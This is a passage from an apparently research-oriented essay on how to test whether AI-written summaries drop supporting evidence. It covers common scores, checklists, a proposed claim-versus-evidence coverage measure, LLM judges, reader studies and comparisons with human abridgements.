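They are a much poorer guide when the loss depends on position, file conversion or unread pages. These causes remove material because of its position or format, so they can remove a claim as easily as the evidence for it. A search excerpt might contain the averages from the nap trial but not the authors' conclusion or their warning about healthy volunteers. An agent that relied on the excerpt could report the data and leave out the claim, which is the opposite of what Strauss wanted.

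Even when a model does choose what to omit, its own earlier summaries may predict what it leaves out better than an editor's would. Trienes and colleagues found that a model's priorities barely changed when it summarised the same documents five times. Priorities were also about as similar between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Strauss and Parshley, by contrast, argued for months about what to cut from the same book.

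## How to test a summary for dropped evidence

A test for dropped evidence has to count claims and evidence separately. The scores researchers usually report for summaries don't do this, and some can improve when a summary loses its figures.

### Why common scores miss the problem

ROUGE, a widely used score, counts how many words or short phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one a person wrote. Suppose the reference for the invented nap trial is "A short nap raised older adults' recall from 11 to 14 words". One model writes "A short nap raised older adults' recall of words", and another writes "Older people who napped remembered 14 words and the others 11". The first sentence contains 8 of the reference's 12 words and the second 4, so the version without figures scores twice as high.

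A related score, BERTScore, compares words by meaning, so it would rate "remembered" as close to "recall". But *Investigating the Use of LLMs for Evidence Briefings Generation in Software Engineering* (Marcelino, Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that both scores correlate only weakly with people's judgments of coherence and factual consistency.

Faithfulness checks don't penalise a summary for leaving things out, and this can also be true when people do the checking. Marcelino and colleagues published a plan for an experiment on one-page research briefings for software engineers. Researchers would read a paper and a briefing written by a person or a model, then rate the briefing's "content fidelity". The questions cover contradictions, misplaced certainty and invented content, but not missing evidence. A briefing with no figures could get full marks, although raters could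 mention the gap in a comment box.

Citation checks can also miss dropped evidence, because every sentence in a report can link to a page that supports it even if the report includes none of that page's data.

An expert who rates a whole summary might notice that the numbers are missing. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, Parkington, Joseph and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings when they compared three modes of GPT-5 with human researchers. The task was to summarise ten studies of virtual-reality exercise games for depression in 250 to 500 words each. Four experienced reviewers read the studies, then rated 47 summaries from 0 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

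| Writer | Average length in words | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Deep Research mode | 313 | 8.06 |
| Human researchers | 306 | 7.97 |
| GPT-5, Agent mode | 137 | 7.58 |
| GPT-5, Auto mode | 91 | 6.95 |

The reviewers barely agreed on which summaries were better. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.43. The correlation can also be low when the summaries are about equally good, because there are few differences in quality to agree on. Either way, the ratings aren't a reliable way to identify a summary that lost its evidence. The Auto summaries were less than a third as long as the human ones and must have left out much more, but they scored only about one point lower.

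The study's other measures wouldn't have revealed the difference either. An audit found no invented study content. Auto and Agent modes had perfect accuracy scores for summarising, and Deep Research, which produced only eight of its ten summaries, scored 0.80. The score apparently measured whether a summary was produced, regardless of its content.

### Checklists

A checklist replaces a single rating with many smaller questions. GAVEL, the test that Dou and colleagues ran on summaries of American court cases, has 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedy sought. A language model extracts each item, with its supporting text, from the AI summary and from an expert's, then compares the two. If an item has one value, a full match scores 1 and a partial match 0.5. If it has several, such as a list of court rulings, the summary gets credit for the ones that match. Most of the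 expert summaries contained facts that weren't on the checklist, so GAVEL scores these extra facts separately.

In the results for each checklist item, the best models usually gave the filing date and the judge's name but often left out the terms of a settlement, even though the prompt had included the checklist's definitions. When Dou and colleagues instead had models read the case documents in chunks and fill in the checklist as they went, the models found an average of 28 percentage points more of the information than the top five models' summaries contained. Filling in a checklist is easier than summarizing because it has no length limit, and the method also picked up many incorrect or unwanted details.

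Dou and colleagues' second checklist, for medical reviews, is better suited to testing for dropped evidence. Its 29 items include the direction of any benefit or harm, the numerical results, the study design, the total sample size, the certainty of the evidence and the reasons for any doubt. A biology undergraduate built it in eight hours from Cochrane's guidance on plain-language summaries, so making a checklist like this need not take much work.

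Dou and colleagues used the medical checklist to test how well software could find the items in 10 full Cochrane reviews, not to score any model's summaries. They compared the software's results with what the student had found in the published human summaries. The best method scored 39.5 out of 100. That score may be too low, because a sample size that the software correctly found in the review would count as an error if the human summary had left it out.

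Someone could use the same checklist to compare a model's summary with the full review, but the checklist has no item for references and doesn't record which claim each number supports. A summary could give precise numbers for a drug's benefits and none for its harms, and still get credit for reporting numbers.

### Counting claims and evidence separately

The procedure below combines parts of published methods. The first two steps come from research that labels the arguments in papers, and the third resembles ARC's fact-by-fact marking. The fourth and fifth follow studies that compare claims with their sources and studies that compare models with people. Nobody has tested the combination, so it is a proposal rather than an established metric.

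1. List the paper's claims and evidence units before reading any summary, and note whether each unit is a result, a sample size, a method, a chart, an example or a reference.
2. Link each unit to the claim it supports.
3. Mark which claims and which units appear in the summary.
4. Decide whether each surviving claim is weaker than in the paper, equally strong or stronger.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a human summary of the same paper and the same length.

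The annotators have to list the evidence before they read the summary, because afterwards they may be more likely to notice the evidence it contains. They also need a rule for dividing the evidence into units. "Sixty people who napped recalled 14 of 20 words" could be one unit or two, and the choice affects every later number. Qualifiers such as "in healthy volunteers" belong in step 4, since counting them as evidence too would penalise a summary twice for the same omission.

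The counts give four measures:

claim coverage = claims kept / claims in the paper

evidence coverage = evidence units kept / evidence units in the paper

gap = claim coverage − evidence coverage

support kept = units kept for surviving claims / all units for surviving claims

Suppose a paper makes 10 claims and backs each with four evidence units that support no other claim. A model and a person each summarise the paper in the same number of words, and neither summary keeps a unit without its claim.

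| Measure | Model's summary | Human summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claim coverage | 6 of 10 (0.60) | 5 of 10 (0.50) |
| Evidence coverage | 8 of 40 (0.20) | 12 of 40 (0.30) |
| Gap | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Support kept | 8 of 24 (0.33) | 12 of 20 (0.60) |
| Faithfulness | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both summaries are completely faithful, and a single coverage score would make them look similar, since the model kept 14 of the 50 items (0.28) and the person kept 17 (0.34). Only separate counts of claims and support show that the person dropped one claim and kept nearly twice as much support for the rest.

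The gap can mislead on its own because it tends to be small when a summary keeps few claims. If a third summary kept two claims and two of their eight evidence units, its gap would be 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, the smallest of the three. But it would have kept only a quarter of the support for those claims, the worst result of the three. Support kept can also mislead on its own, because a summary that kept one claim and all four of its evidence units would score 1.0 despite dropping the other nine claims. A fair report would therefore give claim coverage, the gap and support kept.

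Short summaries tend to prioritize claims over evidence, so a positive gap doesn't show that a model behaves unusually. In the example, even the person's summary has a gap of 0.20. The difference between the model's gap and the person's is more useful, and here it is also 0.20. One paper isn't enough to establish that difference. If a second annotator thought the model had kept five claims instead of six, the model's gap would fall from 0.40 to 0.30. Researchers would need to average the difference over many papers.

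They would also need to report each type of evidence separately. If 10 of the 40 units were references, the eight units the model kept could all be references or include none. Evidence coverage would be 0.20 either way, but keeping only references would count against the prediction that references disappear first, while keeping none would support it.

Matching the lengths takes some care, because two of the three GPT-5 modes in the psychiatry study fell far short of the length they were given.

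### Judging the strength of a claim

Step 4 needs a rule for deciding when a claim has become stronger, and counting words such as "may" isn't enough. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek also rated the conclusions, 50 times each.

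Past-tense versions of a conclusion scored 0.36 lower than generic versions on a five-point scale of how widely the conclusion applied, and hedged versions scored 0.30 lower. But past-tense versions seemed very slightly more credible than generic ones, while hedged versions seemed less credible. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" mainly broadens a claim, while changing "might reduce" to "reduces" also makes it more certain, so an annotator should record scope and certainty separately.

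The results also depend on who judges. Compared with laypeople, psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the generics as applying less widely, while both models rated them as applying more widely. Relative to laypeople's ratings, changing a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point and raised ChatGPT-5's by 0.2 points. A ChatGPT judge might therefore rate "reduced" and "reduces" more similarly than a psychologist would.

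The participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Only 6% picked the bare generic, and 64% picked "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 picked the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek mostly agreed with the participants. These were survey answers about single sentences, so they don't show how either model would write or judge a summary. But they are a good reason to have at least one specialist check the strength of the claims.

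### When a language model does the marking

Marking every claim and unit by hand is slow, so researchers will want to use an LLM judge. But Fox and colleagues found that such judges are bad at detecting omissions in clinical notes.

Their best single judge gave the incomplete note the lower score 69% of the time when a fact had vanished entirely, 61% when a fragment remained, and 53%, close to guessing, when the note had stated the fact twice and lost only part of it. Summaries of research could easily leave such fragments. One that drops "120 people" but still mentions "a large trial" might seem to have kept the sample size. The judge caught 68% of critical omissions but only 59% of those that Fox and colleagues classed as supporting, which isn't encouraging for a test of supporting evidence.

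Asking about one listed unit at a time should reduce errors but won't remove them. Dou and colleagues compared several models' marking with people's. When a checklist item had a single value, GPT-5 agreed with people only 57% of the time about how well two summaries matched. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, agreed with people 74% of the time.

Errors like these could create a false gap between the scores for claims and evidence. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the surviving claims but only 70% of the surviving evidence, because a figure is short and easy to miss. A summary that kept half of each would score 0.45 for claims and 0.35 for evidence, a gap of 0.10. Using the same judge for the human summary would cancel out some of this error but perhaps not all, because a model's summary that copies the paper's wording may be easier to mark than a human one that paraphrases. Researchers should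 mark a sample by hand and report the judge's accuracy for claims and evidence separately.

### What readers notice

Counts show what a summary lost, but not whether readers miss it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed three versions of a paper's abstract to 69 readers who knew about machine learning: the original, a rewrite of the original by Llama 3.1 8B, and a version Llama wrote from the full paper.

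Readers complained about missing numbers and results in all three kinds of abstract. The researchers counted 19 comments about a lack of quantitative detail in the human abstracts, 28 about gaps in evidence in the rewritten ones, and 22 about a lack of concrete substance in the ones that Llama wrote from scratch. These counts came from open-ended comments that another language model sorted, with a researcher checking some of its work, and they don't show which version had the fewest figures. One reader took the lack of results in a human abstract as a sign that an AI had written it.

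When readers chose a favourite, 45% picked the rewritten version, compared with 27% to 28% for each of the others. This preference came mainly from readers who had been told who wrote each version. The rewriting model was given only the original abstract, so it could make the text clearer but could not restore results that the abstract left out. Readers can therefore prefer a more polished summary that contains no more evidence, so asking which version they like best is a poor test for dropped evidence.

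A better test would have readers judge the study. Suppose two versions of the nap paper report the same averages, but one describes a trial with 60 people in each group and the other a trial with six. Readers should be more confident in the larger trial if the summaries give the group sizes, and equally confident in both if they don't.

### Is a link to the data enough?

One objection to this counting is that a short summary should leave out the data as long as it links to them. The objection is reasonable for readers who only want to know what a paper found, and Frazer made a similar argument about his references. The procedure can allow for it by marking each evidence unit as present, linked or absent. A unit would count as linked only if the link goes to the relevant table or passage, since a reader given a link to a 30-page paper still has to search for the evidence.

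But most readers may never follow the link. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated the answers. They checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, about 10%. "Checking" meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address, so they probably read the source even less often. These were paid volunteers with little at stake, and a doctor choosing a treatment might check more often.

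Links can also make readers more trusting without showing them any evidence. In an experiment with 4,927 Americans, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed people answers from Google's AI Overviews with and without reference links. The links raised trust on average, and by about the same amount whether they were valid or broken and invented, though the increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics. Links also made participants click more and spend longer on the results. Ding and colleagues found that random citations raised trust too, though less than relevant ones did.

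The human summary also answers the objection. If a person can fit 12 evidence units into the same number of words as the model's eight, lack of room doesn't explain the difference. An extra claim could still be the right use of the space, depending on what readers need.

### Testing whether an editor's cuts predict a model's

The procedure can show that a model drops more evidence than a person does, but not that it drops the same evidence an editor would. A direct test of that would need a full nonfiction book, an authorised abridgement and a model's summary as long as the abridgement. Researchers could then list the book's claims and evidence units and record which ones the editor and the model each left out.

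Roemmele, Shaffer and colleagues (2023) have already done the matching for novels in *ABLIT*. They took ten English classics and Emma Laybourn's abridgements of them, and paired each original sentence with whatever remained of it. The abridged chapters kept about 62% of the words. In about 17% of the pairs, nothing remained of the original sentence. Five people checked the pairs in a sample of ten chapters, and the automatic matching was very accurate.

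The matching relied on shared words, which worked because about 94% of the words in the abridgements came from the originals. A model's summary would be reworded much more, so researchers would have to match it by meaning. They would also have to make it about as long as the abridgement. When Roemmele and colleagues gave the chapters to T5, an older model not trained on abridgements, it produced an average of 1,157 words per chapter, compared with Laybourn's 2,878. Any shortfall would be easier to spot if researchers worked chapter by chapter and used the abridged chapter's length as the target.

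Roemmele and colleagues also trained a model to predict which words Laybourn would remove. The best version scored 0.569 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Predicting that she would remove every word scored slightly higher, at 0.583, but only because that guarantees perfect recall. When the model predicted a cut, it was right 67% of the time, compared with about 42% when every word was predicted to be cut. The model had learned something about Laybourn's habits, but it missed half of her cuts. It was small and processed only a few hundred words at a time, so a current model might do better.

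In medicine, Lin and colleagues trained a detector, OmitEHR, on the sentences clinicians had chosen for their own summaries before language models were common. It then flagged similar sentences that a model had left out. Two clinicians reviewed its results for 25 hospital admissions. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on LLM judges throughout. But this approach can miss dropped evidence if the human summaries drop it too. A detector trained on press releases, most of which don't mention a study's limitations, would learn to ignore missing limitations.

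OmitEHR finds what a model should have included if clinicians' choices are a good guide. The direct test asks whether an editor's choices predict what the model actually leaves out. A simple statistical model for this would be

log-odds that the model omits a unit = a + b₁ × (editor cut it) + b₂ × position + b₃ × type

Here, a is a constant, and "editor cut it" is 1 if the editor removed the unit and 0 otherwise. If b₁ is positive, the editor's decision helps predict the model's decision, even among units of the same type in the same part of the book. Position would need separate terms for the beginning, middle and end, because models may neglect the middle.

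An invented example with 100 references and 100 results shows why type matters. The editor cuts 90 of the references and 30 of the results. The model omits 90% of the references and 40% of the results, regardless of which ones the editor cut.

| Units | Omitted by the model, if the editor cut them | Omitted by the model, if the editor kept them |
|---|---|---|
| References | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
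| Results | 12 of 30 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| All units | 93 of 120 (78%) | 37 of 80 (46%) |

The editor and the model share only a tendency to drop references, but without the separate rows, this makes the editor's cuts seem to predict the model's omissions well. Dropping references is also part of the editors' habit, however, so separating the rows by type removes some of what the test is supposed to find. Researchers should report both results. The combined row shows whether the editor's cuts help predict the model's omissions at all, and the separate rows show whether they help beyond the general rule that references are cut first.

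Choosing the books is harder. Novels don't have data or references, and copyright keeps most recent nonfiction and its abridgements out of public collections. *The Golden Bough* is old enough to use, and Frazer abridged it himself, but a model may have seen his one-volume version in training and could reproduce his cuts from memory. Dou and colleagues mostly used court cases filed in 2025 to reduce this risk. Commissioning new abridgements from professional editors would reduce it here, but would be expensive.

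Commissioning abridgments would also let two editors shorten the same book independently. Roemmele and colleagues had only Laybourn's versions, so they couldn't separate her taste from what any abridger would do. With a second editor, researchers could measure how well one person's cuts predict another's and use that as the standard for the model. That standard might be low, since Strauss and Parshley disagreed about whole chapters of *The Second Sex*. A model that only roughly matched either of them might still come as close as another editor would.
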